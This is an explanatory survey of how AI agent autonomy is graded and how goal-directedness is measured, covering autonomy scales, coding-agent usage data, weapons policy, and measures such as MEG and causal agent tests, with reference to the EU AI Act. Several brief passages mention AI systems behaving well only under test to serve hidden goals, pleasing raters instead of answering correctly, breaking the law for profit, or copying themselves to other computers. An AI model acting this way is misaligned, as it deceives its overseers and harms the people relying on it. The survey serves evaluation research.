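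People hold an AI system more responsible, and its user less, when the system chose its own means. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave about 160 British and American participants a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, and varied who had chosen what. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's causal role at 82 out of 100 and the AI's at 62. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had picked the method, they rated the user at 51 and the AI at about 80. When the AI had also chosen the goal, having begun to seek power and worked out that money would help, the ratings were nearly the same, at 48 for the user and 78 for the AI.

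These participants' judgments depended on whether the system had chosen the method, and giving it a goal of its own had no measurable further effect. The evidence comes from one fictional crime, but Carro and Lagnado note that legal decisions about causation often rest on common-sense judgments like these. The AI Act would not help a court make the same distinction, because the system is autonomous by the Act's definition in all three versions of the story.

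### Scales for AI agents

Engineers were grading automation long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. The scheme measures autonomy with the five levels from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025).

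Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and they name each level after the user's role. Their example uses the same model, tools and request at every level, with a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
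| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent summarises a page or completes some code on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, they divide the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks which topics to explore, and the user can comment or pause it but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only for passwords, for consent to important steps, and for help when it is stuck |
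| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only read its logs or press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, because the same software could work at any of these levels. They also separate it from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that runs constantly in the background but has only a calculator as a tool has high autonomy and low agency. One that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

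Their "user" can be another AI, unlike in the legal texts. If a medical agent has to consult a chatbot before every step, it has low autonomy on this scale even though no person is involved. Recital 12 refers only to human involvement, so by its standard the same agent is highly autonomous.

The levels of different scales do not match either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and measures for agents, lists the five user roles alongside a scale of AI roles. The AI is a "consultant" at level 2 of that scale, whereas for Feng and colleagues the user is a "consultant" at level 3. A contract or statute that mentioned "level 3 autonomy" would mean little unless it named the scale.

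Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The tester first lets the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. Otherwise the tester gives more help in each round, from simple approvals to advice and shared work, until the agent reaches that rate. The least help it needs determines its level. This method is hard to reconcile with the idea that autonomy is separate from capability. A clumsy agent that never asks for anything would get a low level because it fails alone, even though its developers designed it to run alone. Any agent would also tend to get a higher level on easier tasks.

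Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, do not run the agent at all. Testing a running agent is expensive and may cause harm, so they inspect the code that connects language models to tools and to each other. They worked with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and graded applications as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes:

- **Actions:** from conversation only to running any code.
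- **Environment:** from tight limits on memory and internet access to full access to the internet and the host computer.
- **Orchestration:** from a fixed sequence of interactions between agents to one with no set end.
- **Human in the loop:** from always consulting the user to never doing so.
- **Observability:** from dashboards that users can follow to no logs at all.

Some of this is easy to find in the code. For example, AutoGen has a "human_input_mode" setting, and an agent set to "never" does not wait for human input once it has started.

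Three researchers graded ten applications by inspecting their code. Eight got the highest grade for actions, and in seven the agents never consulted the user. The graders' overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On actions it was only 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools, which are hard to trace. The code can also be misleading about human control, since a person may be talking to one agent while many sub-agents work out of sight. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as an inexpensive preliminary check but object that it does not capture how user and agent interact.

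### A test for a single task

The US Defense Department defines autonomy by one task, the choice of a target, rather than by general levels. Under its Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces the full definition, which includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

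The result can differ from a rating on a general scale of autonomy. A missile that steers itself a long way to a ship its operator picked is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its steering is. Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters in the early 1990s, was arguably already autonomous, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

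Unlike autonomy in the AI Act, the classification also has practical consequences. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires approval from three senior officials before most autonomous weapons enter formal development and again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt unless they have a mode intended to work autonomously. Some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt.

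Even such a narrow test leaves hard cases. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether the operator or the software selected the targets.

The test also has to account for the difference between what a weapon can do and what its users let it do. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

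### How long agents run on their own

The same choice arises with coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks for approval before each action. The researchers timed every turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September 2025, though this figure fell somewhat after mid-January. The evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. METR's figure measures task difficulty, not running time, so it is not directly comparable with the turn lengths. Still,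 Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people gave agents less freedom than the agents could handle.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. A regulator would conclude that oversight had weakened or strengthened depending on whether they counted approvals or interruptions.

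The agent affected the results too. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic also sampled almost a million actions by agents its customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, though this is probably an overestimate, because the model that classified the records sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

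These numbers come from one company, and the data on turns come mostly from programming. Turn length is also a crude measure of autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same job sooner and so appears less autonomous. But the longest turns grew steadily, without jumping when new models came out, which suggests that users' trust and the product's design mattered in addition to the models' capability. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together produce autonomy, so it is not a fixed property of a model or system.

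This qualifies Feng and colleagues' view that the developer decides how autonomous a system is. It also fits poorly with Article 3(1), which refers to how a system is "designed to operate". A provider can choose the default settings, but the user decides whether to supervise the system while it runs.

### Is there a single scale?

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reject the idea of levels. They argue that a language model that answers once and stops has no agency, however advanced it is. It becomes an agent when software puts it in a loop where it calls a tool, observes the result and acts again. They regard this as a change in how the system is built, and criticise the EU and the American standards agency NIST for describing it as a matter of degree.

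Another objection is that autonomy comes in degrees, but the degrees don't form one scale. Carro and Lagnado treat autonomy as having several dimensions, and *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of authority that people and AI can divide between them. Two of the AutoGen applications illustrate the problem. GPT-Academic can run any code, has full access to its surroundings and sets no limit on exchanges between its agents, but it always consults the user. AutoTx never consults the user, but it has only preset tools and works in a protected environment. AutoTx is more autonomous by the standard of recital 12, while GPT-Academic has the higher grade on three of the other attributes. Deciding which is more autonomous overall requires deciding how much each attribute counts.

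Defenders of scales can answer that a scale only has to suit its purpose. The metamodel itself combines its four kinds of authority into five levels. The levels of driving automation, which ARC cites as a model for regulation, also combine several factors, including where the car may drive and who takes over when something goes wrong. They work because they concern a single task, and the weapons directive has the same advantage.

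The loop also allows for degrees of autonomy. It explains how a system can act repeatedly, but two agents with the same loop can differ greatly in how often they stop for a person, as the AutoGen setting and the Claude Code data both show. Osmond and Jego's criticism of the wording of Article 3(1) is stronger. A program that translates one letter and an agent that can rewrite a live database both satisfy "varying levels of autonomy", and the Act attaches no duty to any particular level.

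## Goal-directedness judged from behaviour

The European Commission accepts that an AI system can have objectives that nobody wrote down, if an observer can deduce them from its behaviour. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied for more than fifty years when a thing's behaviour justifies describing it as pursuing a goal, and some have tried to measure how strongly it pursues one.

### The intentional stance

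Much of this work goes back to a philosophy paper, *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), which describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, one traces the electrical signals through the circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the *design stance*, one follows the program's instructions and assumes that nothing breaks. From the *intentional stance*, one assumes that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will make the most rational move. The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent had little choice but to treat the machine as a rational player.

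People also predict what animals will do from what the animals want and have noticed. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can tell which way it will go without knowing anything about its brain. When such a prediction fails, people usually revise their view of what the other party knew or wanted before they doubt its rationality. That habit is sensible, but it makes claims about goals hard to refute.

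Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He called the decision to ascribe them "pragmatic", and did not argue that chess computers really have desires. A player can take the intentional stance towards a chess computer while the person repairing it takes the physical stance, and neither is wrong. Dennett's later summary, *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), applies the term "intentional system" to any system that people can predict this way, "whatever its innards".

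Goals of this kind may not be facts about the system. In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal matter that an observer can guess well or badly. On the second, it is more like having style or talent, where the answer can depend on who is judging. A regulator would presumably prefer the first view to hold for goals, since two inspectors should reach the same answer about the same product.

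### Any behaviour maximises something

Writing a goal as a utility function makes the problem of refuting such claims precise. Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. One can write down a utility function that gives 1 for exactly the movements the creature makes and 0 for anything else:

U(history) = 1 if the history is the one that happened, and 0 otherwise

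AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other. The agent maximises this function perfectly, and one could write a similar function for a broken printer.

The researcher Rohin Shah used this point against a common argument about AI risk, which holds that advanced systems will tend to become consistent maximisers of expected utility and will therefore pursue goals. If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, knowing that a system maximises one does not help predict what it will do.

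*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives more examples. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. A reward of zero for everything also fits every system's behaviour, since no other action would have earned more.

A useful definition therefore has to limit which utility functions count. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) mentions two ways to do this. One is to consider only the effects of a system's actions, not the actions themselves. The twitching creature has hardly any effects, so there is little for a utility function to reward. The other is to penalise complicated utility functions. A function that lists a thousand separate twitches is no shorter than a plain record of them, so it explains nothing.

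### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They compare how probable a system's observed behaviour is under two kinds of description. A *device* description is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* description specifies a goal, from which one can work out the best actions.

The simplest cases come from Dennett. Newton's laws directly predict the curved path of a falling stone, which saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would not explain. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is easier to describe by its goal, even though its policy network can play well by reacting only to the current position, without looking ahead.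 A mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts a great deal.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, with a starting probability of one half for each kind:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the agent descriptions, and D is the same average over the device descriptions. In the ideal version, a description ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a description 10 bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much. This weighting deals with the triviality problem because a goal that merely lists everything the system did gets almost no weight.

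Orseau and colleagues tried a simpler version on a triangle in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenters chose the triangle's path. A device could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move. An agent could have any one of the balloons as its goal and could make some mistakes.

| Path of the triangle | More probable explanation | Probability of the other explanation |
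|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | device | about 4 in a billion |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | device | less than 1 in 10 million |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | agent | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | agent | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | device | 8% |

For the straight path, the behaviour was about 940 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions, so the probability of an agent was 940/941, or 99.9%. The clumsy path was even stronger evidence of a goal, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would hardly ever have led to it.

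Whether the triangle counts as an agent depends heavily on which descriptions the researchers allow. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon but turned towards the green one before arriving. If agents may occasionally change their goal, this triangle was almost certainly an agent; otherwise, the device explanation fits better. A triangle looking for an empty corner would probably not have counted as an agent, because the researchers allowed only balloons as goals.

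The ideal version also has a technical problem, because a long enough device description can contain an agent. "Work out the shortest route to the magenta balloon and take it" is, after all, a rule from inputs to outputs. The device explanation is then penalised only for the extra length of the planning program, however much goal-seeking the observer sees. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time as well. This could make everything look like an agent, so they propose giving agents a lower starting weight to compensate. They acknowledge that the result is subjective, since it includes the observer's biases and background knowledge.

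### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure of how strongly something pursues a goal, which differs from the probability that it is an agent. They call a decision goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that an observer can predict the decision well by assuming that it optimises that function. The measure is named *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) after their method of prediction.

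Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then moves left or right. To measure how goal-directed the mouse is towards the cheese, an observer assigns a utility of +1 to getting it and −1 to missing it.

A mouse can want cheese without being perfect at getting it, so the observer needs a prediction for every level of competence. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) This keeps out any assumption about the mouse that the utility function does not support. For a single decision, these policies all have the form

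π_β(a | s) = exp(β × u(a, s)) / Σ exp(β × u(a′, s))

where u(a, s) is the expected utility of action a in situation s, and the sum covers all the available actions a′. The number β is the "rationality parameter". At β = 0 the model mouse moves at random, and as β grows it goes to the cheese more and more reliably. With a negative β it avoids the cheese.

The score compares the best of these predictions with a random guess:

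MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)]

The average is over the real mouse's actions, and n is the number of available actions. In a task with several decisions, the terms are added up, and the model policies also take later utility into account.

Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The observer raises β until the model mouse's average utility is also 0.6. This happens at β = log 2, where the model mouse also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. With natural logarithms, the prediction's average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. For a random guess, the average is log ½ = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score.

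| Probability of moving towards the cheese | Best β | Average log probability | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.8 | log 2 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 1 | infinite | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | −log 2 | −0.50 | 0.19 |

As the last row shows, a mouse that usually runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that usually runs towards it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead, but they keep the simpler version.

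The measure provably has three desirable properties. The first is that its score doesn't depend on the units of utility. If the value of cheese is doubled from 1 to 2, and the value of its absence from −1 to −2, the mouse's preferences are unchanged, and halving β gives the same predictions as before. An older method that fixes β at 1 lacks this property. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the same doubling would improve the method's average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018.

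The score is never below 0, since the random policy is always among the candidates, and never above log n for each decision, where n is the number of available actions. A single choice between two actions can yield at most log 2, or 0.69, while a hundred choices between four actions can yield at most about 139. Longer tasks give an observer more chances to see evidence of a goal, so scores from different tasks are not directly comparable.

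Finally, a system scores 0 for anything it cannot influence. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin to decide whether the mouse gets its cheese. Every policy then earns the same, so the most random policy that earns that amount is to move at random, and the mouse scores 0 even if it always goes left.

Often nobody knows which utility function to test. An observer might suspect that a content recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences without knowing in what direction. The observer then names the variables that might matter, such as the users' preferences, and takes the highest score that any utility function of those variables achieves. These variables must exclude the system's own actions, because otherwise the triviality problem returns and every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would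 therefore not be very informative, though its effects on a reader might be a better choice.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome. An inspector concerned about a system's plans for next week can therefore look for evidence in how it tries to influence outcomes tomorrow.

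### Trying the measure out

The first experiments used CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row, and with probability 0.3 the wind moves the agent one square further up than intended. The goal square is worth 10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

In one experiment, the agent took the best action except on a set share of moves, which were random. For the true reward, it scored 2.4 with 10% random moves, 0.20 with 50%, and almost nothing with 90%. When the researchers used a small neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function, the scores were much higher, at 26.1, 2.9 and 0.09. The gap probably arises because the model policies make serious mistakes less often than harmless ones, while this agent moved at random regardless of how serious the mistake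 would be.

The other experiment made the task easier by extending the goal region from one square to four. The agent followed an optimal policy each time.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly fell, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying, although it rose a little at the end. The other score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the reward it was actually optimising. In the top row, the search found a function that scored lower than the true reward, so it can miss the best function. MacDermott and colleagues describe its result as a lower bound.

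The paper also notes that computing the score requires the ability to run different policies in the system's environment, and may take too much computation for large systems. The result depends on the chosen variables, so a system can score low if they leave out what it is pursuing. A low score is therefore not evidence that the system has no goal.

The score also applies only to the situations where the observer watched the system. In the CoinRun training levels, for example, "get the coin" and "go right" would have scored about the same. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a single different action at the start leads them into different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the environment, or examining a system's internal workings, might separate real goals from accidental ones.

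### Ability and willingness

A low score can also mean that a system is trying hard and failing. Suppose a mouse always follows its nose, but its nose is wrong one time in five. It moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and scores 0.19, the same as a mouse with a perfect nose and little appetite. (An observer who also recorded what the mouse smelled would see that it always follows the smell, and would give it 0.69. This is another example of how much depends on the choice of variables.)

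Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities for a given goal, and they calculate it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result possible with the system's capabilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The mouse with the bad nose earns 0.6 on average and could not earn more, so its score is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. The mouse with the perfect nose also earns 0.6 but could have earned 1, so its score is 0.6.

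A language model's capabilities are not known in advance, so the researchers broke a larger task into parts and tested each part alone. They used a simulated table with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In the *information gathering* task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of around 10%. The researchers recorded the model's errors in a separate test, where it only had to find the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 times how high a tower it would build if it measured equally well in the larger task. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated ones 17.5 cm and the model's real ones 16.5 cm, its score would be (16.5 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 0.6.

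In the *cognitive effort* task, the model had the block heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. *Plan and execute* also required building the towers, with a 20% chance that an action would go wrong and a 20% chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia would appear. A *combined* task included everything from the other tasks.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Most of the tested models did not make full use of their abilities, even with five blocks or fewer, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. The shortfall was clearest in measuring, where every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each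 of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

The models' willingness to use their abilities did not always match how able they were. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers when that was the only task, but no better than the others at the larger task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when the researchers made a tower collapse and watched whether the model rebuilt it. The researchers take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model.

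Conversation length did not fully explain why the models fell short of their abilities. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts one after another in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the work themselves, although the longer conversation did worsen Gemini 1.5 Flash's results in some cases. Encouragement had a limited effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its abilities.

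The method assumes that a model understands how the parts fit together and that a small task needs less motivation than a large one. The transcripts mostly support the first assumption. A more serious limit for alignment is that the score covers only the goal in the prompt. A model might measure each block once because its developer trained it to finish quickly. It would then get a low score for building towers, and the test would not show what the model was pursuing instead.

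In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to find its way to a goal square in grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, and compared its moves with the best possible ones. The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in those with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

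The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, the model took the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in the same grid without a key.

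In the chest experiment by Langosco and colleagues, keys were useful throughout training, which explains why the agent would learn to collect them. The model studied by Arghal and colleagues had only a prompt explaining what keys and doors do. Its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it briefly adopted the key as a goal or was just easily distracted. Arghal and colleagues also note that consistent failure may show a lack of ability, and that a system with bad goals may behave well in a test because doing so serves those goals. They therefore examined the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour.

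### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They make their case mainly by changing the story of the mouse.

In one version there is no cheese. The mouse may be searching for it, but no path is better than any other, so searching looks the same as wandering. MEG gives this mouse a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in that grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. They are right, but the objection is weak if the score is read as a measure of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues read it, because a grid without cheese provides no evidence either way. A test therefore has to contain whatever the system might be after. For example, a test on a computer with no network connection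 would reveal little about whether a system would copy itself to another computer.

In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The disagreement is again about which variables to include in the model, and Rajcic and Søgaard think the result depends on that choice. If the utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, every policy earns the same utility and the score is again 0. If the model also records which side the mouse came from, some utility function could favour one side, and a mouse that always went left would score high.

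The objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and it might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Each detail that an observer could add or leave out doubles the number of possible goals, so twenty details give about a million. In CliffWorld, for example, a narrow goal predicted the agent's behaviour better than the goal it was optimising.

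Experiments can settle some of these questions. An experimenter can replace the cheese with cream cheese, much as Langosco and colleagues altered the wall in CoinRun. Arghal and colleagues cite a result that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent behaves optimally, generalises perfectly to new environments, and lets the observer design those environments. They doubt that language model agents meet these conditions. One reply is that, of the million goals, an observer only needs to distinguish those that would lead to different behaviour in situations that matter, such as when a trading agent could profit by breaking the law.

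Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If the two compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's. A mouse that sees its rival walking away from the cheese must work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MEG assumes a single agent whose surroundings do not react strategically. Game theory can handle several agents, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer can sometimes avoid this by treating the other agent as part of the environment. This is reasonable if the other agent behaves stably, but much less so in a market where every trader adapts to the rest.

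Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching agents in realistic simulations for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, without first trying to identify a goal. They admit that such simulations may become outdated as people find new uses for AI agents. An observer who looks for persistence also has to decide what the agent is persisting in, which brings back the question of goals. Rajcic and Søgaard would still accept the existing measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

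Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more general argument. They start from a common account of agency with four conditions: a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that checking each condition first requires someone to make a choice, and they call the set of four choices a *reference frame*.

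A thermostat can be an agent in one observer's frame of reference but not in another's. Its boundary might include only the sensor and the switch, or the heater as well. Either the thermostat or the person who set the dial could count as the cause of the heating, depending on which causes the observer includes in the model. The thermostat's goal might be a comfortable room or just a closed switch. It always responds to the same temperature in the same way, which one observer could call adaptive and another could describe as following a fixed rule.

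Measurements that depend on a frame of reference can still be useful. A train passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 km/h relative to the track, and both figures are correct. Speed limits work because everyone knows they are relative to the road. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but suggest that frames could be chosen by how well they predict or explain a system, which is essentially Dennett's criterion. They have not yet given a mathematical definition of a frame or a formal proof. One of the choices is already fixed in law, since an "AI system" is the whole product and not just the model inside it.

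### Deducing an objective under the AI Act

The European Commission's guidelines do not specify a method for deducing a goal from behaviour, a set of candidate goals, the situations in which to observe the system, or a threshold for goal-directedness. In paragraph 6, the Commission warns against applying the definition "mechanically" and calls for an assessment of each system's specific characteristics.

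Suppose an inspector wants to know whether the Commission's virtual assistant aims to give correct answers or to please the employees who rate it. The inspector could use MEG, with correctness and ratings as the variables, and look at cases where they conflict, such as questions that the documents don't answer. The inspector could also use the method of Everitt and colleagues to check whether the assistant searches the documents as carefully during a long job as it does when searching is its only task. The two methods measure different things, because an assistant could use its abilities fully whenever it tries to be correct and still prefer to please people when it can't do both.

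A single numerical threshold would not work for MEG either. A score of 0.19 is 28% of the maximum for one choice between two actions, but a tiny fraction of the maximum for a hundred choices among four actions. A regulator could use the percentage instead, but would still have to decide whether a mouse that goes the right way four times out of five has an objective.

These gaps matter little for the scope of the Act, because any objective is enough and an observer can always find one. The European Commission also explains in paragraph 10 that not every element of the definition has to be present both during development and during use. An explicit training objective may therefore be enough, without any study of the finished system's behaviour.

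The gaps would matter if a legal duty depended on which goal a system pursues, or how strongly. An authority would then need more than a company's records of past use, because telling goals apart usually requires testing the system in situations designed to distinguish them.

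## Goal-directedness judged from causes and internal structure

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that agency depends on what a system would do if the world worked differently. They use the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so blocking the pipe is not its goal, though someone who only watched the water stop might think it was. Other researchers look inside a system for a goal that guides its calculations. Both kinds of evidence could help to tell a goal from a coincidence, but they are harder to obtain than a record of behaviour.

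### A causal test for agents

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy. It lands on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. A mouse that chooses right therefore gets the cheese with probability

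p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and one that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30. An experimenter changes one thing at a time, gives the mouse time to get used to it, and watches whether its choice changes.

| Setting | Chance of cheese, choosing right | Chance of cheese, choosing left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0.75, q = 0.9) | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
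| Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| Ice usually reverses the choice (p = 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| A coin toss decides who gets cheese | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |

A mouse that turns right out of habit does as well in the original setting as one that wants cheese, and a behavioural measure like MEG would give both the same score. In the second and third settings, only the mouse that wants cheese switches to the left.

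The coin toss helps to identify what the mouse wants. The mouse stops responding to changes in the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, so it cared about reaching a particular square only as a means to the cheese.

The mouse needs a chance to learn about each change, for example through many repeated trials. If the experimenter secretly moves the cheese once, after the mouse has settled into its routine, even a very hungry mouse will go the wrong way, but that mistake doesn't show that it isn't an agent.

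Kenton and colleagues present the test as an improvement on the agents-and-devices calculation by Orseau and colleagues, which looks for the shortest description of what a system does. That calculation can barely distinguish agents from devices when a system makes a single choice between two actions, because "it goes right" is already about as short as a description can be. It could also wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

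Kenton and colleagues prove that the new test correctly identifies the decisions in a system and the outcomes they serve, but they assume that agents always choose the best available policy and that the experimenter can alter every relevant part of the environment. Even under these assumptions, the test can fail when two agents have the same goal. For example, it classifies a person and a robot that share one utility function as a single agent.

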